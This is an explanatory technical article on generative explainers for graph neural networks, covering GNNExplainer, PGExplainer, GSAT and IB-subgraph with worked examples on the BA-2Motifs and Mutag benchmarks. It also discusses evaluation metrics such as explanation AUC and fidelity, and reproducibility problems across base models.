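# Generative explainers for graph neural networks: learning which subgraphs explain predictions across a dataset

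## From explaining one prediction to training an explainer on a dataset

Generative explainers are machine-learning models that learn from many examples to pick out the part of a graph that a graph neural network's prediction depends on. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, people joined by social ties, or bank accounts joined by transfers. Graph neural networks predict properties of such data well, but it is hard to see how they reach their predictions. A chemist who learns from one that a compound is dangerous will want to know which atoms led to that answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers on ten tasks, with about two million explanations. They found that no explainer was best in every case and that researchers do not agree on what makes a graph explanation good.

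### One molecule, one prediction

Molecules whose carbon rings carry a nitro group (NO2, one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) can cause mutations in bacteria. A computer can represent such a molecule as a list of atom types and an adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros recording which atoms share a bond. The graph classification task is to label the whole molecule as mutagenic or not.

A graph neural network classifies a molecule by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) breaks each layer of the network into three steps. The network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current vectors. Each node then pools the messages from its neighbours, and finally combines the result with its own vector to get a new one. After one layer, the nitrogen's vector reflects its two oxygens and the carbon it is bonded to. After three layers, it reflects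 atoms up to three bonds away. A readout function then merges all the node vectors into a single vector for the molecule, and must give the same result whatever order the nodes arrive in (*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, 2017). A last layer turns the merged vector into class probabilities. Suppose the trained network, the base model f, gives this molecule a probability of 0.95 of being mutagenic. Every atom has contributed to that number, so we can't tell from the number alone which ones mattered.

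*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines three forms of explanation. A factual explanation is a compact subgraph G_e of the input graph G that f, given the subgraph alone, labels the same as G. Here it might be the nitro group. A counterfactual explanation is a graph as close as possible to G that f labels differently, such as the same molecule with a nitrogen–oxygen bond cut. A model-level explanation is a pattern that f associates with a whole class, such as a nitro group on a ring that recurs across the molecules f classifies as mutagenic.

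Factual and counterfactual explanations can differ. If a molecule has two nitro groups, either one may be enough to keep the prediction, yet removing just one may not change it.

Most explainers discussed here are post-hoc, meaning they explain an already trained model f without changing it. A self-explaining network instead jointly learns to select a subgraph and to predict from it.

### GNNExplainer: a new mask for every graph

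GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues proposed, is the standard example of a per-instance explainer. It looks for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the prediction. Mutual information builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(Y) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction split 0.5 to 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.47 bits. The mutual information of two quantities is the average drop in the entropy of one on learning the other. GNNExplainer applies the idea to one candidate subgraph at a time:

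maximise MI(Y, G_e) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_e)

The first term is constant because f and the input do not change, so the task is to find the subgraph that makes f's prediction least uncertain. But f could assign a high probability to the wrong class on that subgraph. To explain why f predicts a particular class, Ying and colleagues therefore switch to a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to that class when given only G_e. If f assigns "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 on the subgraph, the loss is 0.15 bits, and at 0.50 it is 1 bit.

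A graph with M edges has 2^M subgraphs, which is over a billion for a molecule with 30 bonds, so trying them all is infeasible. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers form the edge mask. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) sets out the procedure that GNNExplainer and its relatives share. The explainer starts from an initial mask and multiplies each edge by its mask value, so that a bond at 0.3 carries weakened messages. It runs f on the masked graph, computes the loss plus a penalty on the mask, and shifts each mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the total. After repeating these steps, it keeps the k edges with the highest values. GNNExplainer's penalty consists mainly of the sum of the mask values, which favours small explanations, and an entropy term, which pushes values near 0.5 towards 0 or 1.

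Each mask value can also be read as the probability that its edge is present, independently of the others. The ideal objective would average the loss over random subgraphs drawn with these probabilities, but Ying and colleagues instead run f once on the averaged graph. Jensen's inequality would justify this step if the objective were convex, but with neural networks it is not. They defend it empirically, reporting that with the penalties in place the search often ends at a good explanation. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) restates the objective with the same caveat.

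Fitting an explainer to one graph at a time means repeating the optimisation for every graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the time complexity of explaining a new graph this way as O(T|E|), where |E| is the number of edges and T the number of training rounds, compared with O(|E|) for an explainer that has already been trained. With, say, 100 rounds per graph, explaining 4,337 molecules takes 433,700 rounds of running the model f and computing gradients.

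GNNExplainer also learns nothing from one graph that it can use on the next. The thirty mask values it fits to one molecule's bonds have no meaning for another molecule, so even after finding nitro groups in a thousand molecules, it starts the next one from scratch. Ying and colleagues proposed summarising a class by aligning the subgraphs found for several inputs with the subgraph found for a reference input, then taking something like a median. But this happens after the separate fits and doesn't improve them. The alignment is also difficult because it resembles finding the largest common subgraph, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently).

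### The objective that generative explainers share

A generative explainer moves the learning from the mask into a network. Its parameters θ come from training on many graphs, and the trained network then produces an explanation for a graph it has never seen. Chen and colleagues wrote down one objective to cover the whole family:

minimise over θ: L_ATTR(G_e, y) + L_INFO(G_e, G), with L_ATTR = −log P_y(G_e | θ, G)

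The attribution loss L_ATTR is low when G_e is a valid explanation for the target label y. For factual explanations, y is the label f predicted for the input, and the loss is usually the same cross-entropy that GNNExplainer uses. The information constraint L_INFO limits how much of G the explanation may retain.

Chen and colleagues note that without the constraint, the problem has a trivial solution, G_e = G. The target is f's own answer on G, so G reproduces it perfectly, and no subgraph can hold more information about the label than G does. This holds exactly for information but only roughly for the probability f assigns to the label. In experiments in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the subgraphs found by a search method called SubgraphX received a higher average probability than the full graphs on five of six datasets. An explainer trained with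 only the attribution loss may therefore learn to drop edges that count against the label, but the loss gives it no incentive to drop edges that have no effect, which may be most of the edges in a molecule.

The simplest constraint is on size, either a cap on the number of edges, a cap on the fraction of the graph, or a penalty on the distance between the adjacency matrices of G and G_e. Methods that build a subgraph edge by edge often stop at a chosen size. A size limit is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for the information in node and edge features, and someone has to choose the limit. A cap that suits a molecule with one nitro group will leave out half the explanation for a molecule with two.

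A mutual information constraint instead penalises MI(G, G_e), which measures how much the explanation reveals about the particular graph it came from. Mutual information can be written using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p || q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. Mutual information is the average of KL(p(G_e | G) || p(G_e)) over input graphs, where p(G_e) is how often the explainer returns G_e across all inputs. It is zero for an explainer that gives the same answer for every molecule. p(G_e) is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible input graph, and the available estimates also require a lot of computation.

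The variational constraint gets round this by putting a simple distribution q(G_e), chosen in advance, in place of p(G_e):

MI(G, G_e) = average of KL(p(G_e | G) || q(G_e)) − KL(p(G_e) || q(G_e))

The last term is subtracted and is never negative, so the average is at least as large as the mutual information. Reducing the average therefore limits the mutual information too.

The average is an upper bound because the formula subtracts a KL divergence from it, and a KL divergence is never negative. Chen and colleagues print the arguments of the subtracted divergence in reverse order; the equation is exact when p(G_e) comes first. If the explainer treats edges as independent, the bound becomes a sum with one term per edge. If q keeps every edge with probability 0.5, an edge that the explainer also keeps with probability 0.5 adds nothing to the bound, and one it keeps with probability 0.9 adds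 0.53 bits. Keeping the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group with probability 0.9 then adds 1.06 bits, while keeping all 30 bonds of the molecule with that probability adds 15.9 bits.

### Two meanings of "learning a distribution"

Chen and colleagues describe generative explainers as learning the distribution of explanatory graphs across a dataset. The phrase covers two different objects.

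The conditional distribution p(G_e | G) assigns a probability to each subgraph G_e of a given molecule G. Suppose an explainer independently keeps each of a molecule's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds with probability 0.95 and each of its other 28 bonds with probability 0.05. Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds then appear together in about 90% of samples, but only about 21% of samples contain those two bonds and nothing else. The distribution differs from molecule to molecule, but the explainer computes it with the same parameters θ across the dataset. PGExplainer, GSAT, RC-Explainer and GFlowExplainer all use distributions of this kind.

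The other is a class-level distribution, p(G | class), which has no input molecule. Each sample is a whole graph that f would place in the class, so samples help show what kinds of graphs f classifies as mutagens. XGNN and GNNInterpreter generate graphs of this kind, and Chen and colleagues list D4Explainer as serving both purposes. A class-level sample cannot explain why a particular compound got its label. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the generated patterns may not exist in the real world, which makes them harder to interpret.

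### BA-2Motifs and Mutag

Researchers like to test explainers on graphs where they already know the right explanation. Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs for this. Each graph starts from a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours. Half the graphs receive a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof) and the other half a five-node cycle, and this motif alone determines the class. All nodes have identical features, so f can only use structure. The paper's text gives 800 graphs, but its table of statistics gives 1,000, as do later papers. The graphs average 25 nodes.

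Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, calculate that the motif makes up 21.6% of the edges in BA-2Motifs. They also point out that the house motif contains the cycle motif, since the house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it. An explainer that finds the house's other five edges but misses the crossing one has therefore given f the motif of the opposite class. More generally, *GraphFramEx* (2022) argues that synthetic datasets are too simple to support broad conclusions about explainers.

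Mutag is the usual real-world dataset. Its molecules average about 30 atoms and are labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used 4,337 molecules, while Chen and colleagues used 2,951, so results reported for Mutag do not always come from the same data.

The answer key for Mutag comes from chemistry. Ying and colleagues counted carbon rings and the chemical groups NO2 and NH2 as correct. Luo and colleagues observed that rings occur in both mutagenic and nonmutagenic molecules, and kept only the two chemical groups. They cited highlighted rings as one of GNNExplainer's mistakes, although Ying and colleagues had presented a highlighted ring as a success a year earlier. Luo and colleagues also left nonmutagenic molecules out of the scoring because those molecules have no motif.

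### Explanation AUC and fidelity

Explanation AUC measures agreement with such a key. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one motif edge and one edge from outside the motif, in which the explainer scores the motif edge higher. Suppose two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.6, and three other edges score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The motif edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

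When the motif is small, an explainer can have a high AUC even if its top-ranked bonds are wrong. In a molecule with 30 bonds, two of them in the motif, an explainer that ranks two ring bonds first and the motif bonds third and fourth has an AUC of 52/56, or 0.93, but neither of its top two bonds is in the motif. A deeper limitation, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows for certain that f uses the motif. AUC compares the explanation with the motif and not with f's behavior, so it measures how plausible the explanation is to people who know the motif.

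Fidelity scores are computed by running f, and are the usual measure of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. Each score takes one extra run of the network. The keep score is the probability f assigns to the label on the full graph minus the probability it assigns on G_e alone. The remove score is the same subtraction with G_e cut out of the graph. Suppose f gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 on the full molecule, 0.90 on the nitro group alone and 0.20 on the rest of the molecule. The keep score is 0.05 and the remove score is 0.75. A good explanation has a low keep score, because G_e alone is enough to produce the prediction, and a high remove score, because the prediction depends on G_e. A coarser version records only whether the predicted label changes, which in this example gives a keep score of 0 and a remove score of 1. Researchers then average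 the scores over many graphs.

Papers name and report these scores inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues call the remove score Fidelity+ and the keep score Fidelity−, but *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two formulas. Chen and colleagues report one minus the keep score, so that higher is better. Papers also differ on which label they measure against. Amara and colleagues use the graph's true label, whereas *Zorro* (2021) uses the class f predicted, and the two give different results wherever f is wrong.

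*Zorro* raises the further problem that the complete input, used as its own explanation, gets the maximum remove score. It also gets a perfect keep score, because keeping everything leaves the input unchanged. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out. An explanation that keeps two of 30 bonds has a sparsity of 0.93. Equal sparsity makes the comparison fairer, although f's output may still change simply because a cut-up molecule is unlike anything in its training data.

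## PGExplainer: one network that scores the edges of every graph

PGExplainer (Luo et al., NeurIPS 2020) trains one small neural network to compute a mask for any graph, whereas GNNExplainer fits a separate mask to each graph. The small network trains on many graphs together while the base model f stays fixed. Explaining a new molecule then takes one pass through f and one through the small network, with no further optimisation.

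### From atom vectors to keep probabilities

The small network works from vectors that f has already computed. After f's last message-passing layer, every atom i has a vector z_i that describes the atom and its surroundings. To score the bond between atoms i and j, PGExplainer joins their two vectors end to end and passes the result through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network:

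ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j])

The score ω_ij can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns it into a keep probability θ_ij. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 1.39 gives 0.8.

In the original experiments, each vector had 20 entries and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units, for a total of about 2,700 weights. The same weights score every bond in every molecule, regardless of the molecule's size. When f classifies single nodes instead of whole graphs, the MLP also receives the vector of the node being classified, because an edge may matter for one node's label but not for another's.

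A network this small can be enough because the vectors already contain the context. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, an extended version of the original paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues replaced the MLP in turn with a linear model, a deeper MLP and a graph neural network. The more complex networks did not produce better explanations.

PGExplainer samples each edge independently once it has computed the edge probabilities, which limits the distributions it can represent. If a molecule has two identical nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, the ideal explainer would return one group or the other. If PGExplainer gives all four nitrogen–oxygen bonds a probability of 0.5, only one sample in eight contains both bonds of one group and neither bond of the other. Users rarely see these samples, because PGExplainer builds the final explanatory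 subgraph from the few highest-scoring edges.

### Relaxed Bernoulli sampling

To find out whether a set of keep probabilities is any good, one could draw a subgraph from them and run f on it. The trouble is that each draw is a yes or a no. Raising a bond's probability from 0.80 to 0.81 usually leaves the drawn subgraph exactly as it was, so the loss gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Relaxed Bernoulli sampling, the two-outcome case of a method called Gumbel-softmax, draws a weight between 0 and 1 instead:

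ê_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij)/τ), with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on the MLP. For any given ε, the weight is a smooth function of the score, so gradients can pass through it. The temperature τ sets how close the weights come to 0 or 1.

A bond with a keep probability of 0.8 has ω = 1.386 (using natural logarithms). If ε is 0.3, the sum inside the brackets is −0.847 + 1.386 = 0.539. The weight is then σ(0.27) = 0.57 at a temperature of τ = 2 and σ(5.39) = 0.995 at τ = 0.1. If ε is 0.1, the weight is 0.40 at τ = 2 and 0.0003 at τ = 0.1. At either temperature, the weight exceeds 0.5 whenever ε exceeds 0.2, which happens in 80% of draws. As τ approaches zero, the weights become yes-or-no draws that keep each bond with its keep probability.

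A low temperature, however, leaves the MLP with little gradient. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is ê(1 − ê)/τ. For the draw ε = 0.1, this slope is 0.12 at τ = 2 but 0.003 at τ = 0.1. Luo and colleagues found that relatively high temperatures worked well, and lowered τ from 5 to 2 during training.

The drawback of this choice is that at a temperature of 2, the bond in the example gets a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 in 95% of draws, so f mostly receives molecules with weakened bonds and seldom ones with bonds missing. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes PGExplainer's masks as approximately discrete and therefore less prone to "introduced evidence", where fractional weights create signals that the input graph did not contain. That description fits a low temperature much better than the published settings.

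### The training loop and its penalties

For each training graph, PGExplainer draws one or more masks, runs f on the masked graphs, and computes the cross-entropy between f's class probabilities on the masked graphs and on the full graph. The gradient flows back through f, whose weights stay fixed, to the edge weights and then to the MLP. In the published setting, training runs for 30 epochs.

The loss also includes two penalties borrowed from GNNExplainer, a size penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 and an entropy penalty with a coefficient of 1.0. In a molecule with 30 bonds, lowering 28 of the weights from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the size penalty by 0.56. The size penalty should apply to the weights ê, since Luo and colleagues say its aim is a sparser explanation. However, they write it as the sum of the absolute scores |ω|, which, taken literally, would pull the scores towards 0 and the probabilities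 towards 0.5.

Without the penalties, PGExplainer did about as well on synthetic datasets, except on BA-Community, where the entropy term was important.

### The original results

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, Mutag and four node-classification datasets, BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. BA-Shapes is a single graph with 80 house motifs attached to a Barabási–Albert graph. A node's label depends on its position in a house. BA-Community consists of two such graphs. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node cycles and three-by-three grids, respectively, to a binary tree.

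PGExplainer had a higher explanation AUC than GNNExplainer on all six datasets. The largest gain was on BA-2Motifs, from 0.742 to 0.926, which is the paper's headline 24.7% improvement. The strongest competitor on that dataset was a simple gradient-based method that scored 0.773, and PGExplainer's gain over it was about 20%. On Mutag, PGExplainer scored 0.873, GNNExplainer 0.727 and another gradient-based method 0.783.

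PGExplainer's speed-up over GNNExplainer ranged from 12 times on BA-2Motifs to 108 times on Tree-Cycles. On Mutag, GNNExplainer took 410 milliseconds per molecule and a trained PGExplainer took 9.7 milliseconds. These figures exclude training, which Luo, Zhao and colleagues later reported took 42.6 seconds on Mutag. With training included, PGExplainer is faster after about 107 molecules. Explaining all 4,337 molecules would take it about a minute and a half, compared with about half an hour for GNNExplainer.

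Luo and colleagues also tested whether the MLP could explain instances it was not trained on. They trained it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. With one training instance, the method amounts to a per-instance explainer. As the training set grew, AUC on the test instances rose and results varied less between runs. A handful of training instances was enough for fairly good explanations. This is evidence that the MLP learns something reusable, but the test was easy. All five datasets were synthetic, so every unseen instance contained a kind of motif that also appeared in the training data. In four of the datasets, the unseen instances were other nodes in the same graph.

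The conference's meta-reviewer praised the empirical results in the paper by Luo and colleagues, but asked them to ensure the work was reproducible and to stop calling the explanations "global". The second request is fair because the MLP, though shared by all graphs, still produces scores for one graph at a time.

Users can combine those scores when the nodes correspond across graphs. Luo, Zhao and colleagues represented brain scans of 460 people as networks of the same 76 regions. They trained a base model to predict which of two behavioural groups a person belonged to, then averaged PGExplainer's scores over people. The resulting regional pattern had a weak but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.33 with one from an earlier statistical analysis.

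### Different base models, different explanations

The request for reproducibility was justified. In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) ran PGExplainer ten times on each dataset, each time with a newly trained base model. They did not hand-pick the base models, and used the version of each that did best on validation data. Explanation AUC averaged 84.59 ± 9.09% on BA-2Motifs and 60.91 ± 17.10% on Mutag, compared with 92.6% and 87.3% in the original paper. On Mutag, PGExplainer was no better than GNNExplainer, which scored 61.98 ± 5.45%. One standard deviation below PGExplainer's mean on Mutag is 44%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random scores.

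Luo and colleagues originally reported a spread of only ±1.3 points on Mutag, but they trained one base model per dataset and repeated only the explainer's training, so their figure leaves out the variation between base models. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of pre-trained model. They also used a different type of graph neural network, so that choice may not explain the whole gap.

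Changing the type of network can have a large effect. Luo, Zhao and colleagues found this when they switched to a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common and simple design. They used code that Holdijk and colleagues had written to replicate the original paper.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, original base model | PGExplainer, original base model | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
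| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| Mutag | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

Luo, Zhao and colleagues read these results as a sign of robustness, because PGExplainer still beat GNNExplainer on five of six datasets. Its advantage over GNNExplainer was robust, but the quality of its explanations hardly was. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer's AUC fell from 0.926 to 0.566, not far above chance, although the GCN classified 95% of the test graphs correctly.

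It is hard to tell whether a low AUC comes from the explainer or from the ground-truth labels. An accurate network must respond to some part of the motif, but not necessarily to every edge, since the house and the cycle differ by only one edge. An explainer that faithfully singled out that edge would get a low AUC.

### Lower loss, worse explanations

Miao and colleagues also tracked PGExplainer during training on Mutag. In the first 5 to 10 epochs, its explanations were good while its loss was still high. After about 10 epochs, the loss fell and the explanations got much worse. The same happened with GraphMask, another explainer that trains a network to produce masks.

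They attribute this to overfitting. The base model f did not train on masked graphs, and the MLP can lower its loss by finding edge weights that push f towards the right answer on the training graphs, whether or not those edges are related to mutagenicity. They suggest that this may be why papers on post-hoc explainers recommend so few epochs. Ground-truth explanations can be used to choose the best point to stop training, but they aren't available for new data, and the loss is no guide because it keeps improving.

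Another possible reading is that the masks become more faithful to f as they move away from the answer key. A lower loss means that the masked graphs reproduce f's predictions more closely, and f may rely partly on something other than the NO2 and NH2 groups. Explanation AUC cannot distinguish this from overfitting. Fidelity scores on graphs left out of the explainer's training would help, since an overfitted explainer should do worse there. Even so, the wide spread between base models of similar accuracy is a problem for anyone who wants to learn chemistry from the explanations.

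Random sampling seems to offer some protection. Luo, Zhao and colleagues gradually narrowed the range of ε until the weights were no longer random. Sampling consistently gave better explanations than deterministic weights on Mutag, but on Tree-Cycles it helped only when they had narrowed the range somewhat.

### Repairs

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reran PGExplainer and kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, which need not connect. Scattered edges cannot contain a whole motif, which lowered PGExplainer's interpretability score most, and they overlap less when the input graph changes slightly, which lowered its stability score. The competing methods searched only connected subgraphs, so the comparison favours them. Luo and colleagues had already proposed a penalty for cases where only one of two edges sharing a node has a high weight,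 but left it out of their main experiments. In a later test on tree graphs, it reduced the average number of separate pieces from 1.62 to 1.50, where the ideal is 1.

Another fix changes the network used to evaluate the masks. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that weighted subgraphs are out of distribution for f. Its method, STORE, runs an explainer to get edge weights, uses Gaussian sampling to build new weighted graphs from them, and retrains a surrogate network on those graphs. The surrogate has at least been trained on graphs of this kind. But explanations of the surrogate are evidence about f only to the extent that the two networks reach their predictions in similar ways, and agreement on the predicted labels would not be enough to establish that.

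Luo, Zhao and colleagues also trained the base model and the MLP together. They first trained the base model alone, then continued training both parts to predict the true label from both the full graph and the sampled subgraph. With a GCN, this raised explanation AUC on Tree-Grid from 0.68 to 0.82, while accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.92. On Tree-Cycles, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 and accuracy from 0.94 to 0.98. This method produces a self-explaining network, so the better explanations apply to the retrained model rather than the original one.

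## GSAT: adding noise to edges to find the ones that matter

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) trains a predictor and an edge scorer together from the start. During training it drops edges at random and gradually learns to keep those needed for the prediction. An edge's importance is the probability that the trained network keeps it. Miao and colleagues proposed GSAT in the paper where they reran PGExplainer on ten base models. GSAT is a self-explaining network, so it explains its own predictions rather than those of an existing model f.

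### The graph information bottleneck

The information bottleneck comes from signal processing, where it means finding a short code for a signal that still preserves the information of interest. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, applied it to finding subgraphs. The aim is a subgraph G_S that reveals as much as possible about the label Y and little else about the input graph G:

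maximise I(G_S; Y) subject to I(G_S; G) ≤ γ

I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, and γ is the limit on how much information G_S may contain about G. In GSAT, G_S is a copy of the input graph with some edges randomly removed, and it is different from the explanation G_e.

Miao and colleagues limit information instead of size because the relevant parts of a graph can vary widely in size. In their example of predicting whether a molecule dissolves in water, the groups that make it soluble, such as OH and NH2, are all small. Those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group of ten carbons and nine hydrogens, and one molecule may contain several groups in different places. A fixed cap on the number of bonds would not suit all these cases, nor would a rule that the explanation must be connected.

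To train a network, they move the constraint into the objective with a weight β:

minimise −I(G_S; Y) + β I(G_S; G)

### Two bounds and one loss

Neither mutual information can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues replace each with a bound. The first term depends on P(Y | G_S), the true probability of each label given the thinned graph, which nobody knows. A predictor with parameters θ supplies an estimate, P_θ(Y | G_S). Substituting it into the definition of mutual information gives

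I(G_S; Y) = average of log P_θ(Y | G_S) + H(Y) + average of KL(P(Y | G_S) || P_θ(Y | G_S))

The last term measures the predictor's error and is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. H(Y) depends only on the data, so raising the bound means lowering −log P_θ(Y | G_S), the cross-entropy loss for classification. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the average cross-entropy is 0.10, the thinned graphs carry at least 0.59 nats of information about the label. Y is the true label here, whereas PGExplainer's target is the output of f.

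The second term has the opposite problem, since it needs P(G_S), the overall frequency of each thinned graph across all inputs. GSAT uses the variational constraint from the general objective for generative explainers, with a simple distribution Q(G_S) in place of P(G_S). If P_φ(G_S | G) is the edge scorer's distribution, with parameters φ, the upper bound is

I(G_S; G) ≤ average of KL(P_φ(G_S | G) || Q(G_S))

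Putting the two bounds together gives the training loss:

minimise over θ and φ: average of −log P_θ(Y | G_S) + β × average of KL(P_φ(G_S | G) || Q(G_S))

Apart from the constant H(Y), this loss is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective it replaces. Training lowers that bound but doesn't guarantee how close it is to the objective's true value.

### One encoder, used twice

The predictor and the edge scorer share one graph neural network and differ only in their last layers. The network first runs on each full training graph and produces a vector h_u for every node u. A small MLP followed by a sigmoid then turns the joined vectors of nodes u and v into the probability p_uv of keeping the edge between them, much as in PGExplainer. GSAT draws a weight for each edge by relaxed Bernoulli sampling, applies these weights to the edges, and runs the same network again on the weighted graph to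 predict the label. Gradients from the loss update both the shared network and the MLP, so the node vectors also adapt to scoring edges.

GSAT samples edge weights at a temperature of 1, lower than PGExplainer's final value of 2, but the weights are still far from binary. For example, an edge with a keep probability of 0.7 gets a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 about 75% of the time.

For molecules and large graphs, Miao and colleagues found it better to score nodes than edges. In a molecule, each atom gets its own keep probability, and a bond's weight is the product of the weights drawn for its two atoms. If both atoms have a keep probability of 0.5, yes-or-no sampling would keep the bond a quarter of the time. Bonds that share an atom also tend to disappear together, which doesn't happen when edges are sampled independently.

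The prior Q is a set of coin flips. It takes the number of nodes in the graph, ignores the actual edges, and includes each possible edge with the same probability r. The divergence then splits into one term per edge:

KL for one edge = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The bound also includes a constant for the pairs of nodes that have no edge between them. Q would join each of those pairs with probability r, but GSAT can only remove edges. At r = 0.7, each unconnected pair adds 1.2 nats. A molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds has 405 such pairs, which add 488 nats in total. The constant doesn't affect training, but it makes the bound far too loose to estimate how much information G_S carries.

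### Why irrelevant edges stay near 0.7

At r = 0.7, the penalty on a single edge is as follows.

| Keep probability p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (nats) | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The penalty is zero when an edge's probability of being kept is 0.7, and it rises on both sides. The penalty for certainly removing an edge is over three times the penalty for certainly keeping it. If an edge makes no difference to the prediction, nothing pushes its probability away from 0.7. *i-WiViG* (2025), which applies GSAT to graphs built from image windows, describes the same balance, in which the penalty is smallest when every edge's probability is r and the prediction loss raises the probabilities of critical edges above r.

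How far an edge rises depends on how much it helps. Let Δ be the amount by which the edge's presence lowers the average cross-entropy. If everything else stays fixed and p can move freely, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(r/(1 − r)) + Δ/β

Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges. In a molecule with 30 bonds, a bond that lowers the loss by 0.07 nats gets a probability of 0.95, and one that lowers it by 0.2 nats gets 0.999. A bond that raises the loss by 0.07 nats gets 0.22. In practice the probabilities can't vary independently, because one MLP computes all of them.

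The noise also makes duplicate evidence worth keeping. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, each depending on one bond, and either group is enough to raise the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.95. A size penalty would favour dropping one group, but in GSAT each group is a useful backup for when the other disappears. If the MLP gives both bonds the same score, as it should when their surroundings are nearly identical, the balance is at about 0.92 for each.

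A subgraph sampled by GSAT is a poor explanation because it includes many edges that matter little to the prediction. If two of a molecule's 30 bonds have a keep probability of 0.95 and the other 28 stay at 0.7, an average sample contains 21.5 bonds. Miao and colleagues instead advise sorting the edges by their keep probability, p_uv, and taking as many from the top as the user wants. GSAT therefore needs no size limit during training, but the user still has to choose one when presenting an explanation.

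The GSAT paper rescales the edge probabilities in each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which makes its pictures of explanations look much sparser than the probabilities themselves. In the example above, the bonds at 0.7 would vanish. The same rescaling would give strong contrast to a graph whose probabilities all lay between 0.69 and 0.71, even though the network had hardly distinguished between its edges.

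*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the graph GSAT's masks retain. On BA-2Motifs they retained 74%, the highest share among the four self-explaining networks tested, although the motif makes up only about a fifth of the edges. Keeping every motif edge with probability 1 and every other edge with probability 0.7 would retain about 76% on average.

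The default value of r is 0.7, but Miao and colleagues used 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and Mutag. They started training at r = 0.9 and lowered it by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reached the chosen value, so that the predictor first learned from nearly complete graphs. Results were generally good for r between 0.5 and 0.9. When r was close to 0, the penalty favoured sparse graphs, and explanations often got worse or varied more between runs.

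### IB-subgraph: the same objective without noise

Yu and colleagues had already built a method called IB-subgraph on the graph information bottleneck. They decided against using a prior like Q because they saw no reasonable prior for the substructures of a graph. Instead, they train a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between G and its subgraph. This network learns to score a graph paired with its own subgraph higher than a graph paired with another graph's subgraph. The better it can tell these pairs apart, the more information the subgraph contains about its source graph.

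The estimate is useful only if the second network is well trained on the current subgraphs. These change during training, so IB-subgraph retrains the second network in an inner loop before every update of the main network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation as a drawback. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV, Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours for 100 epochs of IB-subgraph and about 15 minutes for GSAT.

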